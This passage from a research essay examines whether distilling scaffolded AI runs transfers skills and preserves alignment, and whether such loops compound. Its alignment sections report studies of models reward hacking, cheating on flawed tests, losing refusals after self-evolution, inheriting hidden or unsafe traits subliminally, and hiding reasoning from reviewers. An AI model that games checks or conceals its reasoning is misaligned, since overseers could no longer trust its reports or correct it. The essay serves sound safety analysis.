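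| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair, %) | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 61.8 ± 1.9 | 61.1 ± 0.6 |

The clearest gain was on MLR-Bench, and it came from finishing more papers, since a missing paper scores zero. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers within the two-hour limit, and the second student delivered 50. The average score of delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench shows the same pattern, with 60 of 120 reports delivered before training and 91 after two cycles. The extra papers and reports may have been on harder topics, so the lower averages don't show that quality declined.

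Finishing a long job on time is a useful general skill, but MASS was meant to teach teamwork, and the models used no subagents in the 180 MLR-Bench runs. The gain may also depend on a few topics. Lee and colleagues found it statistically significant when they compared whole trials (p = 0.005), but not when they compared the 12 tasks (p = 0.23).

The gain on ScienceAgentBench is about three tasks out of 102, and the change on DSBench is within the error. Scores on the two coding benchmarks fell by 2.3 and 1.5 points. Each fall is less than two standard errors, so these results are not firm evidence that the model got worse at coding, though neither score improved.

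Whether training on coding runs helps in other domains seems to depend heavily on which runs are used. In *daVinci-Agency*, training GLM-4.6 on one set of its own filtered coding runs improved its general tool use, while training it on another set slightly worsened both its tool use and its performance on customer service tasks.

### What the model forgets

Training can also damage abilities outside the training data, because all tasks share the same weights. The source of the text should affect how much damage it does. If a model writes solutions y to a problem x with probability π(y|x), then

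average of ∇ log π(y|x) over its own solutions = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. At the first training step, a large enough unfiltered sample of the model's own text therefore pushes the weights in no particular direction. Once a verifier has selected among the solutions, the push comes only from that selection.

Training on another model's text also teaches the student to copy details that may have nothing to do with success. Suppose the teacher always writes commands in a format that the student uses 10% of the time. Each use of that format adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss, compared with about 0.1 for a format the student already uses 90% of the time. Much of the early training may then go into changing the student's format.

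This is a reason to expect on-policy training to cause less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues report that their self-distillation from demonstrations caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. MASS, which trained on the model's own selected runs, also lost little on the coding benchmarks. But self-generated data doesn't always prevent losses. In the *daVinci-Agency* ablation, GLM-4.6's average score halved after training on its own unfiltered runs. The calculation above covers only the first step. As the weights change, a fixed set of runs stops being on-policy, and errors in those runs can do lasting damage.

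A model can also become dependent on its scaffold, which is a problem for a developer who hopes to discard it. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-agent-LM on writing missing methods in Django, a large Python project. Inside the scaffold, the trained models beat the untrained ones. When the scaffold was removed and the prompt supplied the file directly, the trained 32-billion-weight model scored 66.6, no better than its untrained counterpart. Removing the scaffold raised the untrained models' scores but lowered the trained 7-billion-weight model's score from 24.5 to 5.9.

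### How wide a loop could be

A loop confined to one kind of work could probably keep working if its scaffold changed. Most of the trained coding models improved in scaffolds they hadn't trained in, and Kimi-Dev needed few runs to adapt to a very different one. Large redesigns would still reduce performance. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that adding or changing tools lowered performance on earlier tasks by at most 5.3%, while changing the agents available for delegation lowered it by up to 34.7%. A loop that reorganises its team of agents every cycle would therefore need to keep retesting on old tasks, and probably to include several scaffolds in its training data.

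The evidence for transfer between domains is much weaker. MASS became better at completing research papers but no better at repairing software, although research often requires programming. A loop meant to improve at all of AI research would therefore need training tasks and reliable checks for each main part. Practice on one part might help with closely related tasks, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to improve the rest.

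## Do the model's aims and honesty survive repeated distillation?

A distillation cycle can raise a model's scores while making it less honest or less safe, because most verifiers check only the work it produces. Paul Christiano designed iterated amplification, in which a model learns from a team of its own copies, partly to prevent this. The hope described in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* is that such a system would perform as well as any other while remaining aligned, that is, while still acting in its user's interests.

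If the first model is aligned, all its successors will be too, provided that two assumptions hold in every cycle. A team of aligned copies must itself be aligned, and a student that learns to imitate the team must not acquire other aims. A failure in one cycle can carry over to later models, because the next team is made of copies of the student.

### Objections to the two assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, disputes both assumptions in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. The room may produce excellent Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Yudkowsky also imagines agents who each work for a single day and learn some algebra, but together design a system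 that requires advanced calculus. None of them understands the design well enough to tell whether it is harmful, so their good intentions can't influence it.

Christiano accepts that aligned agents could unknowingly carry out a harmful plan, but he thinks misalignment comes from specific processes that optimise for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. This works only if people can split difficult thinking into parts without hiding a harmful process in the whole. Christiano wanted to find out by experiment whether they can, but his 2018 tests didn't answer the question because they used a hand-written algorithm to split simple questions.

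Yudkowsky objects to the second assumption because the imitation may be imperfect. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such hidden behaviour, but one that only looks right to a human inspector could have any flaw the inspector can't detect.

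Christiano agrees that exact imitation is unrealistic. He proposes using amplification to produce a smarter overseer, which would examine the student's internal workings as well as its answers. Developers would also search for situations in which the student might behave badly. The student could then be less capable than its teacher without having different aims. Christiano describes both the inspection and the search as hard unsolved problems, and says he would largely give up on the plan if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

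He also paid for good objections. According to *Prize for probable problems*, he awarded Wei Dai $5,000, partly for arguing that a model would struggle to learn corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) from small pieces of work.

### Scaffolds that change behaviour without training

Some evidence on the first assumption comes from scaffolds that don't change the model's weights. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to be honest and harmless, could start exploiting flaws in a task's scoring after reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts.

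*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect from accumulated advice. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and writing down strategies. Adding those strategies to its prompt reduced its refusal rate on requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

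Neither scaffold resembles Christiano's team of copies, but both cases show that a well-behaved model can become a badly behaved teacher. Shao and colleagues didn't distil the strategies into the weights, so we don't know how much of the change a student model would have kept.

### Subliminal learning

Evidence on the second assumption comes from an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

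1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The student learns to reproduce the remaining responses without seeing the prompt about cats.
4. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal.

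The student often names cats, although its training data never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and student with independently chosen starting weights. It also disappeared when they shuffled the numbers in the training data, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). This suggests that the trait is transmitted through patterns specific to the model, rather than through any link between the numbers and cats that a reader would recognise.

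Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, imitating a teacher with the same starting weights moves the student towards the teacher even on unrelated data. The simplest case shows why. Let d be a small change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, teacher and student differ by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and d is

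d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

So the step moves the student towards the trait whenever the two models' outputs differ, and never away from it. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, K, so the overlap becomes (Kd) · (Jd), which can be negative. The result gives only the direction of one small step, so it doesn't predict how much of the trait the student will acquire.

Self-distillation meets the condition because the teacher is a copy of the student. The teacher usually differs only in its prompt, a difference the calculation doesn't cover. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that a prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. If a scaffold changes the teacher's behaviour in an unwanted way, the student could therefore learn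 that change along with the skill.

### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They tried to pass on a preference for wolves to Qwen2.5-7B through adapters of different ranks. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training, 50.4% after training with a rank-32 adapter, and 10.3% with a rank-512 adapter. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt, as the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when they removed Qwen's usual opening instructions.

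Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when training all the weights, although their model had only 160 million of them. They also found weak transfer between models with different starting weights. This table compares students of biased teachers with control students that learned from unbiased ones:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
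|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but they make the effect much stronger. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, which several context distillation methods use, even after screening the student's text for the animal's name and related words. A few hundred texts produced about 90% of the effect that 20,000 did.

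Traits more complex than a harmless fondness for an animal can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it learned from a skilled teacher's unrelated outputs. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gave a teacher an unsafe habit, had it perform safe tasks that didn't call for the habit, and removed any run that contained suspicious keywords. The student still acquired the habit, though in two of the settings the agent wrote a plan but never carried it out.

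Training on the student's own outputs isn't a complete defence, because the verifier can also pass on a trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student with GRPO on answers scored by another model, and that model's hidden trait reached the student through the scores alone. A proof checker has no such traits, which is another reason to prefer one where it exists.

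### Honest solutions from a prompt that encourages cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) is closer to scaffold distillation, because the teacher gets instructions that the student does not. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. They prompted it to pass the tests even if this meant writing special code for the wrong one. It wrote such code in 28% of its solutions.

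The researchers then took ten attempts per problem and kept only the honest solutions, checking the result with a judge model and by hand. They removed the instruction to pass the tests by any means from these examples and trained the model on them. The model then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they left the instruction in the training examples, it cheated less often.

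The likely explanation is the reasoning before the honest code. Half of these texts mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. Trained on this reasoning without the instruction in the prompt, the student learned to think about the tests unasked. Subliminal learning may have contributed, but it can't explain everything, because the same data also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training, but still more than they did after training with the instruction left in.

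The experiment used only 146 training examples from one kind of task, and the researchers didn't test training on the code without the reasoning. They doubt that this mechanism explains cheating in today's leading models. But the experiment shows that a student model can learn its teacher's bad behaviour even when every final answer is checked.

Reversing the prompts can help. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, GPT-4.1-mini learned to exploit a flawed scoring rule when it trained on its highest-scoring answers. When the training examples also included an added instruction to exploit the rule, the model exploited it less than before training. The model presumably learned that such answers were a response to the instruction. A developer distilling a scaffold can apply this by making sure the teacher's prompt never encourages shortcuts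 that the student's prompt doesn't mention.

Extra context can also make a student safer. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher safety instructions and had it score the student's own answers. This balanced safety and reasoning ability better than training on fixed examples did, especially in small models. Context distillation can therefore pass on good habits as well as bad ones, provided the developer knows which habits the context produces. Unknown traits are harder to deal with because existing methods of preventing subliminal learning require knowing the trait in advance, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out.

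### When small lapses spread

If a verifier accepts some cheating, the effects may spread beyond the task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic first trained a model on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training process. When the model learned to hack these tasks, its behaviour got worse on all six of their misalignment tests.

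Direct imitation can have a similar effect. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after a model learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, it cheated successfully on 78% of tasks where the harm was serious, up from 28%. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the cheating spread. Rejection sampling fine-tuning could still create the same problem if it kept runs that passed the tests but included minor cheating.

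Safety can also decline when nobody deliberately rewards misbehaviour. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and all had become less safe. They also trained two 7-billion-weight models with one method, Absolute-Zero, for 200 steps, testing safety every 10 steps, and found a clear downward trend. Some of these models had never had safety training, so part of the decline may reflect a greater ability to follow any instruction, including harmful ones. That can't explain the change in a separate computer-using agent, which refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training but did neither afterwards.

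*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), the most direct test of repeated distillation, reports that aligned models became misaligned after learning from their own safe outputs, and that the decline could build up over several rounds. This is surprising because training on a model's own unfiltered text should at first push its weights in no particular direction, so the drift must come from later steps, from chance in a limited sample, or from how the method selects text. The paper leaves open whether the same decline occurs when each round also improves the model's abilities, the case that matters for a scaffold loop.

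Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests discarding unwanted aims by distilling the skills a model gained through reinforcement learning into the original base model, which is less likely to have harmful aims. But the two models share their starting weights, so subliminal learning could transfer the unwanted traits along with the skills.

### Reasoning that no longer appears on the page

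A scaffold leaves a record of its subquestions, drafts and tool calls, so a reviewer can see how it reached an answer. Distillation can remove that record, as in iterated amplification and Yu and colleagues' experiments, where the student learns to give only the final answer. A student trained this way does any remaining reasoning inside the network, where people can't read it directly.

In the cheating experiment, the suspicious signs were all in the reasoning, while the code was honest. If the student had produced only code, a reviewer would have had no warning before it started to cheat.

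Some reasoning will probably stay visible, because the student may still have to write out its steps on hard problems. But written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues' student, for example, cited past cases it couldn't look up. Rejecting examples with suspicious reasoning is also risky, because the model may learn to leave out the suspicious parts and cheat anyway. It is safer to keep some of such reasoning out of training and use it only to check whether the model has changed between cycles.

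## Does distillation turn one-time scaffold gains into accelerating AI progress?

How much these risks matter depends partly on how much repeated distillation can improve a model. If each cycle soon adds less than the one before, developers can run a few cycles, test the model after each, and stop. If each cycle adds more than the one before, a small flaw could pass through many generations while the model rapidly becomes more capable.

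### The ratio between gains

Suppose the first cycle improves a model by g, and each later cycle adds r times as much as the one before. The gains are g, gr, gr² and so on, so after n cycles

total gain = g(1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches g ÷ (1 − r). For example, with a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.6, the next three cycles add 6, 3.6 and about 2.2 points, and the total never passes 25. If r is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply, and every cycle adds another 10 points. If r is above 1, the gains accelerate. These points are on a scale with no maximum, like Elo ratings.

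| r | Total after 3 cycles | Total after 10 cycles | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 44.6 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 36.4 | 260 | none |

After three cycles, a loop with r = 0.8, which will level off at 50 points, is less than 6 points behind a loop with r = 1, which will never level off. Most published experiments run for three cycles or fewer and have errors of several points, so their results can rule out a very low r but can't distinguish 0.8 from 1.

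### What sets the ratio

A cycle's gain is the scaffold gain, G, multiplied by the retained share, s. Suppose that for every point the model gains on its own, its score inside the scaffold rises by h points. One cycle raises the model's own score by sG and its scaffolded score by hsG, which leaves a scaffold gain of G − sG + hsG for the next cycle. If s and h stay the same, then

r = 1 − s(1 − h)

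If training doesn't raise the scaffolded score, h is 0 and r is 1 − s. For r to exceed 1, h must exceed 1, so training has to raise the model's score with the scaffold more than its score without it. Retaining a larger share of each scaffold gain can't push r above 1. It also doesn't change the total gain, which is the first gain, sG, divided by 1 − r, or G ÷ (1 − h). With a scaffold gain of 20 points and h = 0.5, the model eventually gains 40 points whether it retains 75% or 25% of each scaffold gain, but it needs more cycles at 25%.

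Better distillation therefore makes a loop faster, while a better scaffold or harder tasks make it go further. Gu and colleagues' experiment on shortening proofs provides rough values, because they measured single attempts and the best of 32 after every round. Treating the best of 32 as the scaffolded score gives:

| Test and round | Retained share | h |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, round 1 | 41% | 0.7 |
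| miniF2F, round 2 | 35% | 0.3 |
| miniF2F, round 3 | 15% | 0.4 |
| PutnamBench, round 1 | 8% | 1.5 |
| PutnamBench, round 2 | 10% | 1.3 |
| PutnamBench, round 3 | 7% | 1.2 |

The scaffolded score rose more slowly than the model's own score on miniF2F, where the gains shrank, and faster on PutnamBench, where they held roughly steady. The PutnamBench ratios are imprecise because each gain was under 2 points, but the same model and training method clearly produced different patterns on the two tests. So r can vary for the same method, depending on whether the scaffold can still improve on the model's own results for the tasks used. A loop therefore needs a supply of new, harder tasks.

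The verifier affects both s and h, because the mistakes it misses enter the training data and lead to worse choices inside the scaffold. A new scaffold can raise G directly. In MASS, which redesigns part of its own scaffold, the second cycle seemed to add more than the first, but that comparison is based on few runs. Other loops lost most of their gains by the third cycle. The preprint *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing studies don't yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

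The recurrence describes progress per cycle rather than per month, so progress accelerates over time only if the gains grow faster than the cycles lengthen. If each cycle adds 1.2 times as much as the last but takes 1.5 times as long, progress per month falls by a fifth with every cycle, even though r is above 1.

### The case for compounding

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this possibility in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), which examines what happens when developers shift towards using computation for inference (running a trained model) instead of training larger models. He cites estimates that a tenfold increase in inference often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. A model given a lot of inference can therefore perform like one that nobody has trained yet, and its answers can serve as training data.

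Ord's example starts with a model such as GPT-4o. The developer amplifies it by letting it reason at length, trains a new model to give the same final answers without the reasoning, and repeats. Each iteration might be much shorter than the gap between major pre-training runs. He regards AlphaGo Zero as proof that a small team can use such a loop to go far beyond the previous state of the art, and says the same process could plausibly produce much more capable language models.

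Ord cautions, however, that the loop might level off quickly, take too long per step, or need years of engineering. It might also need rapidly growing models to absorb each new teacher's abilities. This concern is realistic because several students of the same size as their teachers failed to match them. Ord also describes using the amplified model's output to pre-train a new base model. A larger base model may learn more from its teacher, but the extra size would improve it anyway, and the developer has to pay for that size in every generation.

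The writer Gwern made a bolder claim in a January 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025). He argued that much of the point of a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1 is to produce training data for the next model. Every problem that o1 solves can become a training example for its successor, o3. If o1 finds the answer after many dead ends, the developer can delete the dead ends and train o3 on the direct route.

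Distillation can make an expensive answer worth paying for. Few customers would pay a large sum to have one mathematics problem solved, but a developer might if the solution helps every later model. In Forethought's essay, the idea that OpenAI trained o3 on runs of o1 is only a suggestion, so it illustrates the argument but does not confirm it.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives iterated distillation and amplification a major role. A fictional company uses it in 2027 to train a model called Agent-3. Earlier versions of the method had worked mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In the story, it becomes much more powerful once models can also judge the quality of less clear-cut work. A scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but this one highlights a key question, which is whether a model's judgement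 can become reliable enough to replace the tests and proof checkers that current loops depend on.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, expects friction to prevent a runaway loop of self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he agrees that models are becoming central to their own development and predicts rapid progress in the short term. But he thinks that, in hindsight, progress will look more linear than exponential.

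One of his reasons is that AI systems are good at improving a single measured number, while a useful model has to do well on many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training (everything after pre-training) lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks. Similarly, a distillation loop can steadily improve a model's score on one benchmark while its other abilities stagnate or decline, as happened with MASS on software repair. A value of r measured on one benchmark may therefore not hold for general ability.

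He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel, and uses Amdahl's law to illustrate them. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n workers and the rest can't, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

If 90% of a job can be split among agents, 100 agents finish it about 9.2 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents only about 10 times as fast. Copies of the same model also tend to try similar ideas, so a scaffold that adds attempts without variety soon stops finding new solutions to train on, which directly limits amplification.

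Lambert's remaining reason is that people control the resources. Companies have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computation, and he doubts they will give it all to an isolated automated process.

These frictions are real, but Lambert doesn't estimate their size, and a loop can lose a lot to friction and still accelerate. If each cycle would add 1.5 times as much as the last without friction, losing 30% of the gain each time would reduce that ratio to 1.05. He argues from experience of how laboratories work and by analogy with other sciences, where progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. These are good reasons to expect a lower r, though not necessarily one below 1.

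The shortage of checkable tasks is probably a more specific threat to distillation. Chen and colleagues found in their survey of 1,250 papers that self-training degrades without such tasks. For work that is hard to check, Ord suggests generating many essays, editing them several times and keeping only the best. This relies on the model's judgment instead of an external check, so the loop will stop improving the model wherever that judgment stops improving.

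### The price of a cycle

Forethought's essay makes rough comparisons of computing requirements by treating computation as proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens the model processes, whether in training or in use. The essay assumes about 10 trillion training tokens for a model of GPT-4's class.

Suppose a developer takes a million problems and samples 64 attempts at each, with 20,000 tokens per attempt. This produces about 1.3 trillion tokens, which by this rule takes around 13% as much compute as the original pre-training. That is feasible for one cycle. But if the next set of problems is hard enough to make the model's chance of success per attempt ten times lower, finding each solution takes ten times as many attempts on average, and generating the data takes more compute than pre-training did. Another tenfold drop in the success rate would raise the requirement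 to 13 times the pre-training compute.

Successful training should prevent this by raising the model's chance of solving the harder problems before it attempts them. The resources each cycle needs therefore depend on how quickly the model improves relative to how quickly the problems get harder. In AlphaZero's case, equal steps in rating still required ten times as much computation, even though checking the result of a game took almost none. Agent tasks also require running software and waiting for tests.

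Commercial use of distillation is only weak evidence that its gains compound, because a round of distillation can pay for itself by reducing later scaffold costs even if it contributes little to the next round.

### How strong is the wider feedback loop?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the feedback from better AI to faster AI research as a whole. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stay fixed. This requires

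return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the long-run improvement in algorithmic efficiency from more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less training computation to reach a given level of ability. The second term measures how much research effort increases as AI improves, and the third measures how much AI ability increases as efficiency improves.

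The three terms have to be multiplied because each link weakens or strengthens the effect of the one before it. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual increase at roughly 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising.

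Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of 0.6. As in the recurrence, a loop of that strength fades without outside help, but it still multiplies the long-run effect of that help by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, if the elasticities stay constant. AI could therefore greatly speed up progress while companies keep hiring researchers, but it could not sustain the acceleration by itself.

Neither percentage is precise. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which range from 1.4–2 times in one survey to about 4 times at Anthropic. The 15% depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Estimates for the whole training process run from 3.5 to 10 times a year. All else equal, moving from the lower figure to the higher would nearly halve the threshold, which could determine whether the 9% is above or below it. In a note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), two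 of the economists write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

The acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves one necessary part of training but not another. If each part uses half of the computation, making one ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of the original, and even eliminating that part's computation would cut it only to 50%. They expect the largest gains on tasks whose results take few resources to verify, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains on tasks whose results take many, such as designing new architectures.

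These estimates don't give a value of r for distillation. In the models that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better AI leads to more training data only through economic growth. An AI model that writes its successor's training data creates a more direct link, and their calculation has no separate term for it.

### When progress is fast but doesn't compound

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from what he calls a recursive reproduction number:

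R = χa ÷ σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability would raise the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

In the simplest version of the model, adding researchers or computation speeds up progress without changing R. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop is self-amplifying, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first be too slow to notice. The length of each development cycle also limits the speed. With R = 1.5 and six-month cycles, an improvement's effect can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much computation the developer adds.

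Burtsev also shows that several organisations can together form a self-amplifying loop even if none has one alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other. Their combined R is then 1.1. If the leader learns nothing from its competitor, the combined R is only 0.6. Many of the coding projects that train on a stronger company's agent runs resemble this one-way case. They help weaker models catch up, but they can't sustain a loop unless the leader learns from something they discover.

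### What developers disclose

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one such cycle in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning, sampled solutions from it, and kept the correct and readable ones. It then fine-tuned its original base model on about 600,000 of these solutions and about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, and applied more reinforcement learning. It also used the data to train smaller models from other companies.

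This is large-scale rejection sampling fine-tuning, and it shows that a leading developer found the method useful. But a single pass isn't enough to estimate r, and the later reinforcement learning makes it hard to tell how much the pass contributed. DeepSeek also appears not to have released the data, as Hoogland noted on the forum LessWrong, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly.

Later model reports cover agents in more detail. The 2026 reports on KAT-Coder-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, discuss how tool formats and scaffolds in the training data affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. This helps us judge transfer, but to judge compounding we would also need to know which earlier model produced the runs, what help it had, and how much the new model gained from them.

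Companies also have reason to keep such details private, because the details could help competitors. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders see only what laboratories publish, which leaves out the most advanced work. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research, and very few estimates of what they spend on training data. These two budgets would cover most of the cost of a distillation loop.

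### AI that does research on AI

The figures that laboratories do publish mostly measure something else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports how much engineering and research the company's Claude models carry out:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.
- When Anthropic asked its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the average improvement rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
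- On 129 occasions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, Anthropic's best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025.

Using AI to do research and distilling scaffolded runs are separate processes, although each can help the other. A company could get all these benefits from AI doing research while training its next model only on text written by people. It could also distil scaffolded runs into every new model while people did all the research. Faster training code shortens each distillation cycle, and an AI that does research might design better scaffolds and verifiers. Distillation might in turn make that AI better at research.

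Anthropic argues that its evidence implies compounding acceleration even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because each person can direct far more work. The median respondent in its survey of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the newest model as without AI, though Anthropic suspects that the true figure was lower. Even if the estimate is accurate, it could reflect a one-time increase in speed. The increase compounds only if the extra research produces a model that raises productivity again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI doesn't yet meet this condition.

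### Isolating the effect of distillation

Even a detailed record of a laboratory's progress wouldn't show how much came from distillation, because outside improvements can hide a weakening loop. If every cycle also benefits from b points' worth of new computation, human data or better algorithms, the recurrence becomes

next gain = r × last gain + b

With r = 0.6, b = 4 and a first gain of 10 points, every later gain is also 10. A company would see steady progress, even though the gains would shrink each time if the outside help, b, stopped. If b grew each time, the gains would appear to compound.

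In a separate note on measuring research agents, METR (2026) similarly argues that estimating how much AI contributed to research progress requires separate estimates for human work and training computation, and that the results appear only after a new model exists. Published examples of AI contributions also lean towards successes.

A laboratory could measure the effect of distillation by training two successors to the same model with equal compute. One would learn partly from its predecessor's scaffolded runs, and the other would get the same amount of data from other sources. The difference between them would be the gain from one cycle. To estimate r, the laboratory would have to repeat the comparison in the next generation, using new runs from the distilled successor. For the largest models, this would require an extra training run in every generation. The experiment would be affordable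 with smaller models, but r might change with size, since larger students sometimes learned more from the same scaffold.
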